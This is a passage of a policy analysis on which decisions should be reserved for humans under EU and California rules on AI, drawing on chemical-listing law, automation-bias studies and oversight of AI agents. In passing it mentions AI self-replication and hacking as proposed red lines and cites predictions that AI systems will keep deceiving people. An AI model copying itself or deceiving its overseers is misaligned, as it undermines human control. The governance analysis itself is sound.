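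Employers' groups told the same committee that the bill regulated even low-risk software in businesses of every size and would lead to costly litigation. They also feared it would discourage tools that could reduce bias in human decisions. They accepted the concern about dismissals based solely on software but thought the bill went well beyond it. The final version meets some of these objections by requiring less of reviewers and excluding contractors, but CDF Labor Law notes that it still applies to public and private employers of any size.

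### Sign-off without a judgement

Amazon's warehouses show that a supervisor's power to override a system may mean little. In 2018, a lawyer for the company told the US labour board that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles reports that a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. Knowing that supervisors could override the system doesn't tell us whether anyone considered those 300 cases.

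In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner described this pattern as "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise fully automated process. He warned that rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once that person is involved. In the same year, Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, whereas in an automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. Nominal sign-off can therefore benefit an employer both by taking the decision off the list and by supplying someone to hold responsible if it turns out badly.

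Wagner's warning applies less to Article 22 now than when he wrote it, because *SCHUFA* lets a court look beyond a human's formal sign-off. It applies more strongly to SB 947, under which a reviewer may corroborate the software's output with the software's own data. California's legislature did address the problem Elish describes in another bill it passed in 2026, AB 2575, which covers software that advises clinicians. As Tobey and colleagues explain, the bill protects health workers' choice to override the software and prevents developers and deployers from using that choice as a defence when patients sue.

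### Experiments on people who check machines

The experimental evidence on whether sign-off is usually nominal is fairly discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them could see the full image, so access to the evidence did not protect them from bad suggestions.

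*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment on hiring, comes closer to the decisions on AI lists. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, using CVs of controlled quality and recommendations from a simulated AI system. People who worked alone, or with unbiased recommendations, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. In some conditions, the bias affected even those who thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status before the screening made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. The participants worked online and had less at stake than recruiters, but they also had no boss pressing them to hurry.

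Delaying the AI's recommendation seems more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These obstacles made people less likely to accept wrong advice than explanations alone did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. A company that lets its reviewers choose their own software may well end up with the design that does least to stop them from accepting wrong advice.

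AI agents make the reviewer's job harder by asking for approval so often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the research and describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to the prompts they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. The paper also argues that supervising automation erodes the skills it requires, because people who rarely do a task themselves get worse at noticing when it has gone wrong. If so, a reviewer who passes every test in the first year might fail in the third. Some of the evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, so it is more useful for identifying the problem than for measuring it.

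### Specifying involvement

This evidence shows that human checking fails under the conditions employers find most convenient. It doesn't prove that checking is useless, and a rule can require different conditions. An entry could require the reviewer to look at something the software did not produce, such as the employee's own explanation, and to record a provisional view before seeing the software's recommendation. SB 947 allows the first but doesn't require it, and doesn't address the second.

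Review time is easier to regulate, but it is weaker evidence of a proper review. A cap of six cases an hour would not make reviewers careful, though it would remove the employer's main reason for wanting careless approval, which is speed. It would also require more staff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers before they tire and training them to recognise fatigue, and a company could easily add both to its rules.

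Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Under SB 947, a reviewer's adverse finding binds the employer, but a junior manager who keeps blocking dismissals may expect to be punished for it. SB 947 protects employees who help to enforce it, but it is unclear whether an ordinary refusal counts as helping to enforce it. AB 2575 protects clinicians more clearly because it covers the choice itself.

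Regulators can measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. For human judgement, this rate is probably the closest equivalent to a laboratory test that can detect 0.1% of DEHP in a piece of vinyl, but employers can manipulate it. If 10 of 200 recommendations are wrong, an employer could tell its reviewer to refuse 5% of all recommendations. Ten random refusals would stop, on average, only half of one wrong recommendation (10 × 10/200), yet the refusal rate would match the error rate. An inspector therefore needs to check whether the reviewer refused the right ones, either by having someone re-examine a sample from scratch or by planting flawed recommendations among the real ones.

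The legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto raise a further objection in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). They think EU law trusts people partly because human flaws are familiar, and they ask whether the benchmark for involving a person should be the quality of decisions or something else. If measurements show that well-prepared reviewers correct no more errors than they introduce, accuracy is no longer a reason to keep the decision on the list, and defenders of the ban need another reason, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

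### Two hundred warnings in an hour

Suppose software in a warehouse recommends 200 warnings, each because a worker's idle time exceeded a limit. A manager approves all of them in an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each.

If a warning counts as discipline under SB 947, the employer has a reasonable defence. Eighteen seconds is enough to open the log and see that the idle time was over the limit, and the statute permits corroboration with the software's own data. The Labor Commissioner could reply that reading the same number twice is not corroboration. If the Commissioner won and each warning counted as a separate violation, the penalties would total $100,000. But someone would have to report the case to the Commissioner, and the workers would have notices saying that a person had reviewed and corroborated the result.

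The employer would be in a weaker position under the GDPR, provided the warnings affect the workers significantly, for instance because a third one leads to dismissal. A manager who approves all 200 warnings the software recommends in an hour draws strongly on it, and under the authorities' guidelines the approvals would count as a token gesture. The employer would therefore need one of the exceptions in Article 22. A rule modelled on Article 14(5) of the AI Act might add little protection, because a second manager could see the same recommendations and approve the same 200 warnings in another hour.

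This manager would fail a rule that required independent information, since nobody had asked any of the workers why they were idle. The lack of refusals is more ambiguous. If the software's recommendations were typically wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a batch of 200 containing no errors would be less than 1 in 25,000 (0.95²⁰⁰), so a careful manager would almost certainly have refused some. But if only one in 1,000 were wrong, that chance would be about 82%.

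To find out which is true, an inspector could pick 40 of the warnings at random and have someone investigate them properly, starting with the workers' explanations. If 10 of the 200 were unjustified, a sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. If any turned up, the manager would have approved them without noticing what was wrong, and the employer would have to explain what the manager's 18 seconds of review had added.

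## Which decisions belong on a list

Human review takes time and often adds little, so a list that reserved every decision for people would leave them too little attention for each one. Drafters need listing criteria, the conditions a decision must meet to go on the list. Chemical law bases some criteria on hazard (the harm a substance can cause) and others on risk (the harm it is likely to cause in practice).

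### Hazard and risk in chemical law

REACH's Article 57 sets the tests for a substance of "very high concern". For cancer, inherited genetic damage and reproductive harm, scientists must know or presume that the substance has the effect. A substance that persists in the environment and builds up in living things must also be toxic, unless it does both to a very high degree. Officials can also list a substance case by case, on scientific evidence of probable serious effects that raise an "equivalent level of concern". They later used this ground to add hormone disruption to the reasons for listing DEHP.

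None of these tests depends on whether the substance reaches anyone. For the restriction list, Article 68 of REACH requires an "unacceptable risk", and the decision must also take account of whether alternatives are available. A carcinogen that never leaves a sealed reactor can therefore go on the Candidate List but would be hard to restrict.

Article 68 also contains a shortcut based on hazard. If a substance causes cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm and consumers could use it, the Commission can propose restricting consumer uses without the usual assessments by ECHA's committees. The likely reason is that nobody can enforce factory precautions, such as issuing gloves and measuring the air, in people's homes.

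The case for listing by risk is that dose determines whether a hazardous substance harms anyone. Marx-Stoelting, Ritz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards*, a position paper from a meeting of experts in Berlin, point out that chemicals with similar hazards can differ in potency by many orders of magnitude. They give ethanol as an example. EU rules on biocides exclude substances with certain hazards, so if officials classified ethanol as a carcinogen, companies could no longer sell it as a disinfectant, though people could still drink it. Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues (2021), in *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology*, ask how a regulator who considers only hazard could tell whether titanium dioxide, a suspected carcinogen as an inhaled dust, is safe in toothpaste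 or wall paint. They also warn that when bans follow automatically from a classification, opponents will attack the classification. Manufacturers challenged the classification of titanium dioxide, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2022.

Defenders of listing by hazard reply that regulators often discover the safe dose too late. In 2002, West Virginia's guideline for PFOA in drinking water was 150 micrograms per litre. By 2025 the US federal limit was 4 nanograms per litre, 37,500 times lower (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026, *Is Persistence a Hazard?*). Because PFOA persists, people go on drinking it long after production stops, so a regulator who sets the limit too high can't undo the mistake.

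Even careful assessors can disagree widely about a safe dose. Between 2016 and 2018, Dutch, American, EU and German agencies calculated acceptable levels of PFOA in blood that ranged from 89 down to 2 nanograms per millilitre, according to Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*. Listing by hazard avoids this calculation, but it doesn't end disagreement. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called the weedkiller glyphosate a probable carcinogen, while EU and US regulators concluded that it wasn't.

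REACH will probably keep mixing the two approaches. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that in April the Commission abandoned, for its current term, a legislative revision it had announced in 2020.

Drafters of AI lists can base an entry on hazard or on risk. An entry based on hazard depends on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone, so it can outlast any one model and apply before anyone has been harmed. It suits decisions whose effects outlast the software, such as taking a child into care. But it can easily cover too much. A cash machine that wrongly refuses a withdrawal could leave someone stranded at night, but requiring a bank clerk to approve every refusal would be excessive. An entry based on risk also takes into account how likely an error is, so it would exclude cash machines because they are rarely wrong. However, it requires error rates,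 which keep changing and which the regulator may not have.

### The AI Act's criteria

For Annex III, the AI Act uses risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. To judge whether a new use is at least as risky as those already listed, the Commission must consider the eleven factors in the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **The system:** its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how far it acts autonomously or lets a person override it
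- **The harm:** what it has already done or given serious cause to fear, how severe and widespread it could become, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome
- **The people affected:** whether they can opt out, and whether they are vulnerable or much less powerful than the organisation using the system
- **Counterweights:** the likely benefits, and the protection and redress that EU law already provides

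Under the factor on reversal, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. The maker of a system that refuses patients medical treatment therefore can't argue that a refusal is easy to reverse because the patient can appeal.

The Act gives the factors no weights, and the European Commission says it has some discretion in applying them. The Act also doesn't say whether a new use must be as risky as the riskiest use on the list, the average use or the least risky one. In REACH, "equivalent level of concern" refers to a fixed set of properties, whereas under the Act the Commission compares new entries in Annex III with old ones. If the least risky entry is the benchmark, a single badly chosen entry lowers the threshold for every later one. Legislators never explained how they had applied such factors to the original entries, which makes the benchmark harder to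 identify. The Commission also cannot add a use that falls outside Annex III's eight areas, however dangerous it is, and doesn't have to review those areas until August 2028.

Article 5 has no written criteria for new prohibitions. For its 2026 review, the Commission inferred two conditions from the Act's purpose. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that the current prohibitions don't cover, and other EU legislation must leave a gap. When one member state suggested a ban on AI systems that develop malware, for instance, the Commission thought other laws seemed to cover the risk.

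Neither condition mentions probability or benefits, so Article 5 is closer to listing by hazard. Its newest ban, however, depends partly on how well a company controls the hazard. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits companies from selling a system that is intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator with reasonable safeguards stays legal, even if its underlying model is as capable of making these images as a banned system's.

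### Red lines and a scoring scheme

Some researchers want "red lines" that AI systems must never cross. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a red line should be clear, with the forbidden behaviour well defined and measurable. It should forbid behaviour that is obviously unacceptable, meaning that it does severe harm and plainly offends social norms. It should also apply universally, across contexts, places and times. The group also wants compliance to require more than a simple output filter, so that developers have to build safer systems.

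The group's candidates include an AI copying itself without authorisation and breaking into computer systems, but the group admits that others do not fully qualify. Whether a chemistry answer amounts to advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation and discrimination mean different things in different countries.

Most barred decisions would fail this test as well. Breaking into a hospital's computers is wrong whoever does it, but employers lawfully dismiss people every day, and the objection is only to software doing it alone. California and the EU already disagree about that objection, so a ban on automated dismissal isn't universal. Clarity is the only property that every entry needs.

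A company deciding what to give its own agents needs finer distinctions. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a scheme for teams that work with AI. The team rates each task on four points: how well defined it is (structuredness), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), how much damage an error would do (consequence), and how well AI has done this type of task so far (demonstrated capability). The ratings determine how much autonomy the AI gets. These are some of the combinations:

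| Task | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to check, long record of success | AI works alone within limits | A person checks a sample | A person reviews every result |
| Fairly well defined, fairly easy to check, short record | A person reviews every result | A person does the work with AI's help | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | A person does the work with AI's help | A person does the work with AI's help | No AI |
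| No record | A person does the work, with AI on trial | A person does the work, with AI on trial | No AI |

AI stays under full review when the consequences are high, even if its record is excellent. A named person is accountable for the output at every level of autonomy. AI gains autonomy only after several rounds of work with few errors, and loses it immediately after a critical error. Any team member can trigger the demotion.

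Bara has not tested the scheme in real teams and describes its thresholds as estimates. A task marked "No AI" can also get stuck in that category, because AI can improve its capability rating only through evidence from less autonomous work, and the task produces no such evidence. To get it, a company would have to let the AI make practice decisions that don't take effect and compare them with what people decided.

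### Two arguments for barring a decision

These criteria mix reasons that depend on how well AI performs with reasons that don't. Drafters should know which of them supports an entry, because that determines whether better AI weakens it. The argument from performance has three premises:

1. A wrong decision of this type does serious harm.
2. An AI system deciding alone would do more harm than a person, because it errs more often, repeats the same error across many cases, or makes errors that nobody can reverse.
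3. Requiring a person prevents more harm than it causes through delay, expense and that person's own mistakes.

Irreversible harm raises the stakes of a decision, but it doesn't show that AI is worse than a person at making it. A patient who loses a leg through a doctor's mistake can't get it back either. Irreversibility counts against AI in particular only where software acts so fast that nobody can catch its errors in time.

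The main objection is that the second premise may stop being true as AI systems improve. Once they do less harm than people, the argument supports removing the entry or even barring people from deciding alone. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject any time limit on human oversight because some of their arguments would apply indefinitely. But many of those arguments are predictions that AI systems will continue to deceive people, show bias and pursue harmful goals, and evidence could prove those predictions wrong.

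The other argument makes no claim about error rates:

1. Some decisions are legitimate only if someone can answer for them, or only if the person affected has received another human being's judgement.
2. An AI system has no job, money or office to lose, and its judgement is not a human one, however accurate it is.
3. A person must therefore make these decisions.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) turns a similar idea into a two-stage test. The test first excludes any use that violates minimum rights and only then compares the remaining options on performance, so high accuracy can't make up for a violation.

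Answerability alone is a fairly weak reason to bar AI from individual decisions, because people can answer for decisions they didn't make. Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's promises, and a minister answers for thousands of letters she never reads. It would be unfair to blame someone who couldn't have prevented the outcome, which is Elish's point about the moral crumple zone. But a company can avoid that without having the responsible person approve every case, by giving them the power to set the system's rules and switch it off.

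A duty to give someone a human judgement requires a person in each case, but it may leave the person it is meant to protect worse off. A patient might well prefer software that gets her diagnosis right to a sympathetic doctor who gets it wrong. If the judgement is owed to her, it seems she should be able to waive it, much as the GDPR lets people consent to automated decisions. A waiver is a good answer for patients who have a real choice, but a weaker one for employees whose employer asks them to sign it.

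### When better AI undermines an entry

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, and its staff get 5% of them wrong, or 500 on average. An appeals body can correct up to 600 errors a year. A corrected error does one unit of harm, because the claimant waits for the money, and an uncorrected one does ten. If the staff's mistakes are independent of each other, the number of errors almost never rises above 600 in a year, so the average harm is about 500 units a year.

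The office is considering software that runs every claim through the same model. In an ordinary year, the software makes few enough errors for the appeals body to correct them all, or will once it improves. But in a bad year, a faulty update makes it reject a whole class of valid claims, and it gets 3,000 claims wrong. The appeals body corrects only 600 of these. At 1 unit of harm for each corrected error and 10 for each of the 2,400 left uncorrected, the total is 24,600 units.

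| Who decides | Errors in an ordinary year | Chance of a bad year | Average errors a year | Average harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 500 | None | 500 | 500 |
| Early software | 800 | 1 in 20 | 910 | 3,700 |
| Better software | 100 | 1 in 20 | 245 | 1,325 |
| Software with fewer faulty updates | 100 | 1 in 100 | 129 | 345 |

The early software makes more errors than the staff and does more harm. The better software makes half as many errors as the staff but does more than twice the harm, because its errors come all at once and overwhelm the appeals body. A regulator who compared only error rates would therefore lift the ban too soon. If faulty updates cause a bad year less often than about once in 61 years, the software does less harm than the staff, and the performance-based entry is no longer justified.

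The office could also deal with shared errors without a ban, by having someone judge 50 of the software's claims afresh every month. In a bad year, 30% of the software's decisions are wrong, so the first monthly check would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the office then went back to the previous version, the total for the year would be about 342 errors, few enough for the appeals body to correct. The better software's average harm would fall from 1,325 units to about 112, and the office would check 600 claims a year instead of reviewing all 10,000. Anyone defending the third premise of the performance argument therefore has to compare the ban with safeguards that take less work, as well as with doing nothing.

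An entry that rests on a claimant's right to a human judgement is equally well founded in every row of the table, but the additional harm to claimants from keeping it grows as the software improves. With the better software and monthly checks, keeping the staff in charge causes claimants about 388 more units of harm a year than letting the software decide (500 − 112). People who defend the right have to argue that it justifies this additional harm.

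Real staff make shared errors too, such as when they have the same prejudice or follow the same misleading instruction from a manager, so the case for the ban would be weaker than the table suggests.

### Using nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreement on the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the United Kingdom promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In August it joined the United States and France in a commitment to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use them. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) finds that efforts to govern AI in nuclear command still centre on keeping a human in the loop.

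Nearly 100 countries attended a summit in Seoul in September 2024 that produced a similar statement, but it wasn't binding and China didn't sign it (Fortune, 2024). Two months later, though, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China both declined to join a more general declaration on military AI at the next summit, in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

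The hazard alone is enough to put the decision to launch nuclear weapons on a list. The performance argument supports the entry too, since a mistaken launch is irreversible and nobody can measure an AI system's error rate on a decision that governments have almost never made. Under HAIF, AI is not used for decisions with high consequences and no performance record. A government also has to answer to its people for starting a nuclear war. The British phrase "political control" reflects this reason, which would remain however well an AI system performed in tests.

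The strongest objection is that a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning and might simply accept what the software reports, which would make the sign-off a formality. The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment matters because it extends human involvement to the analysis of the warning. This requirement is much vaguer than a ban on AI launching a weapon, since the commitment does not define which actions are "critical". The AI Act can't settle the matter because it does not apply to military systems.

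### Refusing parole

Several of the Article 7 factors favour listing parole decisions. A prisoner can't opt out and has little power against the parole board, and nobody can give back the extra months in prison. But it is hard to show whether software or a board performs better, because the board will probably find out if a released prisoner commits another crime but never learns that someone it refused would have stayed out of trouble. HAIF would keep AI out because the result is hard to check and the consequences are serious, though the board's members lack the same information.

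The better reason is that the prisoner is owed a hearing from a person, who can consider, for instance, whether the prisoner has changed since the events in the file. That reason supports listing only refusals of parole. Software could grant parole, and a board would hear every case that the software didn't grant. Listing only refusals fails when approvals are scarce, as with the ten interview slots, but one prisoner's release doesn't prevent another's.

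Such an entry would leave the public exposed to the software's mistaken releases. Approvals would therefore need a justification based on performance, for which there is at least some evidence, because the authorities can count how many released people reoffend.

### Cutting power to a district in an emergency

Requiring a person for the decision to disconnect electricity customers could do great harm. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency drops, and the operator may have to disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent a much wider blackout. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, simple relays start doing this automatically at 49 hertz. A person would take too long, so the third premise of the performance argument is false.

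HAIF gives the wrong answer here because it leaves out speed. It requires a person to review every result of a high-consequence task before the result takes effect, even if the task is well defined, easy to check and backed by a long record. Article 7 works better because it requires the Commission to take the system's benefits into account.

If a power shortage lasts for days, the operator has time to plan which districts to disconnect and for how long. People who depend on ventilators at home could die, and residents who lose power every evening can reasonably demand to know who chose their district. An official who decides the order of the districts and the protected addresses in advance can answer them without approving each cut. The list entry should therefore bar AI from setting that order alone but allow software to disconnect the districts.

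## What evidence is needed, and who must supply it

Criteria for listing a decision are of little use without facts to apply them to. A regulator who wants to know how often software recommends unfair dismissals needs records that employers hold and have little reason to hand over. The law deals with this problem through the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Who loses matters especially for a list of barred decisions, because evidence about a new technology is usually inconclusive.

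### How REACH divides the burden

*Shifting the Burden of Proof in Chemicals Legislation*, a 2003 law article, puts the burden of proof at the centre of the debate that led to REACH. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance still says that the regulation "places the burden of proof on the companies", which is true of registration and authorisation but not of restriction.

| Procedure | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
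|---|---|---|
| Registration | A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must supply data on its properties and safe use | In principle the company may not sell it, but in practice it usually goes on selling while ECHA asks for more data |
| Restriction | The authorities must show an unacceptable risk | The substance stays legal |
| Authorisation | The applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists | The use must stop |

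Registration has produced a great deal of data, much of it poor. In 2025 ECHA made 214 checks on about 1,200 registrations, which led to 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The agency judged 70% of that year's replies sufficient. ECHA tends to check files it already doubts, so the average file is probably better than these figures suggest. But an older screening for Germany's environment ministry, BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, found only one file that met every requirement and reached no firm conclusion on 42% of the files. Companies had often used data on similar substances or argued that they didn't need to test. The files have since improved, according to the EU's Transition Pathways site, but ECHA's report on 2021 to 2025, summarised by Certifico (2026), still lists poor data and late updates among the main problems.

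The results are worst for PFAS. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), EU law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most of these chemicals, so the principle of "no data, no market" has largely remained theoretical. A third of member states made no targeted checks on PFAS between 2020 and 2025. Requiring companies to supply data achieves little if they can sell their products before anyone has checked it.

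Under restriction, the authorities do most of the work. Wirth, Reihlen and Jepsen (2021), in *Advancing REACH*, studied nine restrictions for the German Environment Agency and concluded that the procedure works well overall. Scrutiny by ECHA's committees and comments from industry helped to prevent unwanted side effects. But they looked for ways to reduce the authorities' workload. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, objects that companies "profiting from the marketing of harmful chemicals" don't carry the burden (EEB, 2021).

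When France proposed to restrict hazardous substances in disposable nappies, for example, manufacturers didn't have to prove that the nappies were safe. ECHA's risk committee could not rule out a risk to babies. The Commission nevertheless declined to support the proposal because the risk was uncertain, according to *A coherent approach to continuous use of the most harmful substances* (2023) by the environmental law charity ClientEarth.

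With authorisation, the same uncertainty should count against the company. ClientEarth argues that the Commission mostly ignored this and approved applications from companies that had not proved their case. The EU's courts agreed in at least two cases. In 2019 the General Court annulled an authorisation for two lead pigments used in paint, after Sweden argued that safer alternatives were already on sale. The Commission had allowed customers to use the pigments only where they really needed them, which suggested that the applicant hadn't shown which uses needed them. In 2023 the Court of Justice partly annulled an authorisation for chromium trioxide because too much about workers' exposure remained uncertain. So putting the burden of proof on companies changes the outcome only if the regulator is willing to refuse those that fail to meet it.

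The AI Act's rules for changing Annex III resemble those for restriction. The Commission must justify adding a use, and to remove one it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk. If the evidence is inconclusive, the list stays as it is. A company whose use of AI is on neither list doesn't have to send the Commission any data about it, so the Commission doesn't get even the limited data that ECHA receives. When it reviews the lists, it depends largely on what governments, interest groups and journalists have noticed.

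### The Commission's first review

The European Commission published its first review of Article 5 and Annex III on 20 May 2026, after missing a deadline in August 2025. The Commission took its evidence from member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

The Commission asked member states for their views at four meetings in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need to change Article 5, and many said the same about Annex III. The reason they repeatedly gave was that the law was too new for anyone to have experience of it. A few suggested additions. One wanted Annex III to cover software that helps public authorities decide on driving licences, firearms licences and permits to work with explosives. The Commission found "scant evidence" that these uses were risky enough to include and decided to monitor them.

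The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Companies sent 150, associations 93 and civil society organisations 56. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20% wanted more uses classified as high-risk. Most did not ask the Commission to remove anything.

These percentages are hard to interpret, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped a question as satisfied with the list. Ten per cent of 547 is about 55 people or organisations. The Commission doesn't say how many answered the question on prohibitions, but if only 200 did, those 55 would be more than a quarter of those who answered. In any case, a consultation is better for collecting arguments and examples than for counting votes, since respondents choose whether to take part.

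For incidents, the Commission relied mainly on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor uses AI to gather reports from public sources, mostly the media. It contained 3,791 incidents for the 17 months from January 2024 to May 2025. Officials sorted them as follows:

- Almost half fell outside the AI Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU law, such as copyright and data protection rules.
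- About 10% probably came under the Act's rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.
- Some concerned unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address, and others were hypothetical.
- About 30%, or roughly 1,140, deserved a closer look. Two thirds of these were relevant to Article 5 and one third to Annex III.

For each incident in the last group, the officials asked whether an existing entry covered it and, if not, whether the practice met the criteria for a new one. Cameras that detect traffic offences, for example, seemed less risky than the police uses in Annex III, because the consequences of a traffic offence are usually milder than those of a crime. Some reports contained too little information for the officials to classify them.

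### One gap and a long list of things to watch

The review singled out Article 5's failure to prohibit AI systems that generate sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation didn't cover these systems, because they don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

The review contributed little to closing this gap. In March, Bertuzzi's *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026) reported that the Commission had already told a member of the European Parliament that the bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Legislators were by then pressing for a ban, and negotiators agreed on one on 7 May, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026). The review came out 13 days later.

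The Commission marked many other practices for monitoring only, including emotion recognition in migration, addictive design, scams, political disinformation, and chatbots that act as companions or therapists. Several of the monitored practices involve decisions that a list of barred decisions might well cover: who may rent a flat, who gets motor or home insurance, how a company pursues a debtor, and whether to order an evacuation. The Commission said it would pay particular attention to data on "actual harms" in the area that includes housing, insurance and emergencies.

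The review does not mention AI agents. Some of its findings still apply to them, but it does not address whether software that takes many actions in a row creates risks that a list of uses would miss. This is partly because the incidents it covers end in May 2025. The next review may be different. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

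### How well incidents measure harm

The European Commission acknowledges that the incident databases it used are incomplete and partly unverified, and that many of the incidents happened outside Europe. Because the incident descriptions are so short, it gives many of its results only in phrases such as "substantial part".

The main problem is that some harms are much easier to notice than others, and a larger sample of press reports would not solve it. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude image of her knows that someone has harmed her, and a journalist can see why it matters. The 390 applicants whom an agent never considered don't know that software excluded them. Suppose one type of AI system harms 1,000 people a year and a fifth of the cases reach the press, while another harms 50,000 and only one case in 1,000 does. The database will contain 200 incidents of the first type and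 50 of the second, although the second harms 50 times as many people. This difference in visibility may be why the one gap the review singled out concerns a harm that victims can see.

The database also doesn't record how many decisions the software makes in total. Fifty reports of unfair dismissals could mean that software is wrong in half of all cases or in one case in 100,000, depending on how many dismissals it recommends. Incident reports can show that a type of harm exists, but not the error rates on which the argument from performance depends.

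Excluding hypothetical harms makes sense for a database of news stories, because a journalist's speculation is weak evidence. But the Article 7 factors also cover harm that has not happened yet. If a use is new, or so dangerous that nobody has tried it, all the evidence about its harms is hypothetical. An incident database could never have justified a rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons.

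### The case for waiting

The Commission's main reason for not proposing more changes was lack of experience. The prohibitions had applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The high-risk rules did not apply at all, and the guidelines on them were unfinished. The Commission expects that a fuller assessment will be possible once the prohibitions have applied for at least a year and common problems emerge. They had already applied for 15 months when it wrote this, so it presumably means a year of enforcement.

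There is a good case for this caution. A new entry might duplicate an existing one whose meaning the guidelines or a court would soon have settled. Companies would have to adapt to a list that was changing before it had taken effect. Other laws may be enough, as the Commission thinks they might be for malware. The Commission must also repeat the review every year, so it can correct an omission fairly soon if the evidence appears.

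But for some uses the evidence can't be gathered soon. Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration, where it currently counts as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for one, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. Those rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody could have had such evidence in 2026. The Commission could instead have asked whether the safeguards were likely to work, for example by testing whether border guards notice when the software misreads a frightened person.

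The Commission will also learn less from enforcement than it hopes if few authorities are operating. By March 2026, only eight member states had told it which office would be their single point of contact for supervising the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Waiting is therefore most reasonable for harms that victims can recognise and report. For hidden harms, a regulator may wait for years and learn nothing unless someone has a duty to look for them.

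### Evidence from before the harm

Regulators can learn a lot about a decision before they let software make it. The cheapest method is an evaluation, in which someone runs the software on prepared cases. To look for discrimination, a tester can submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores. This works even if no applicant has ever complained. However, the results apply only to the version tested, and the developer may have tuned the software to do well on a familiar test.

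In a trial, software assesses real cases but has no power to decide them. An insurer could have software assess every request for a scan for six months while its clinicians decide as before, then ask independent doctors to review the cases where the two disagreed. The doctors should also review some of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have been wrong. The Commission hopes to learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. These could provide similar evidence, but they are voluntary, so a company that expects its product to do badly can decline to take part.

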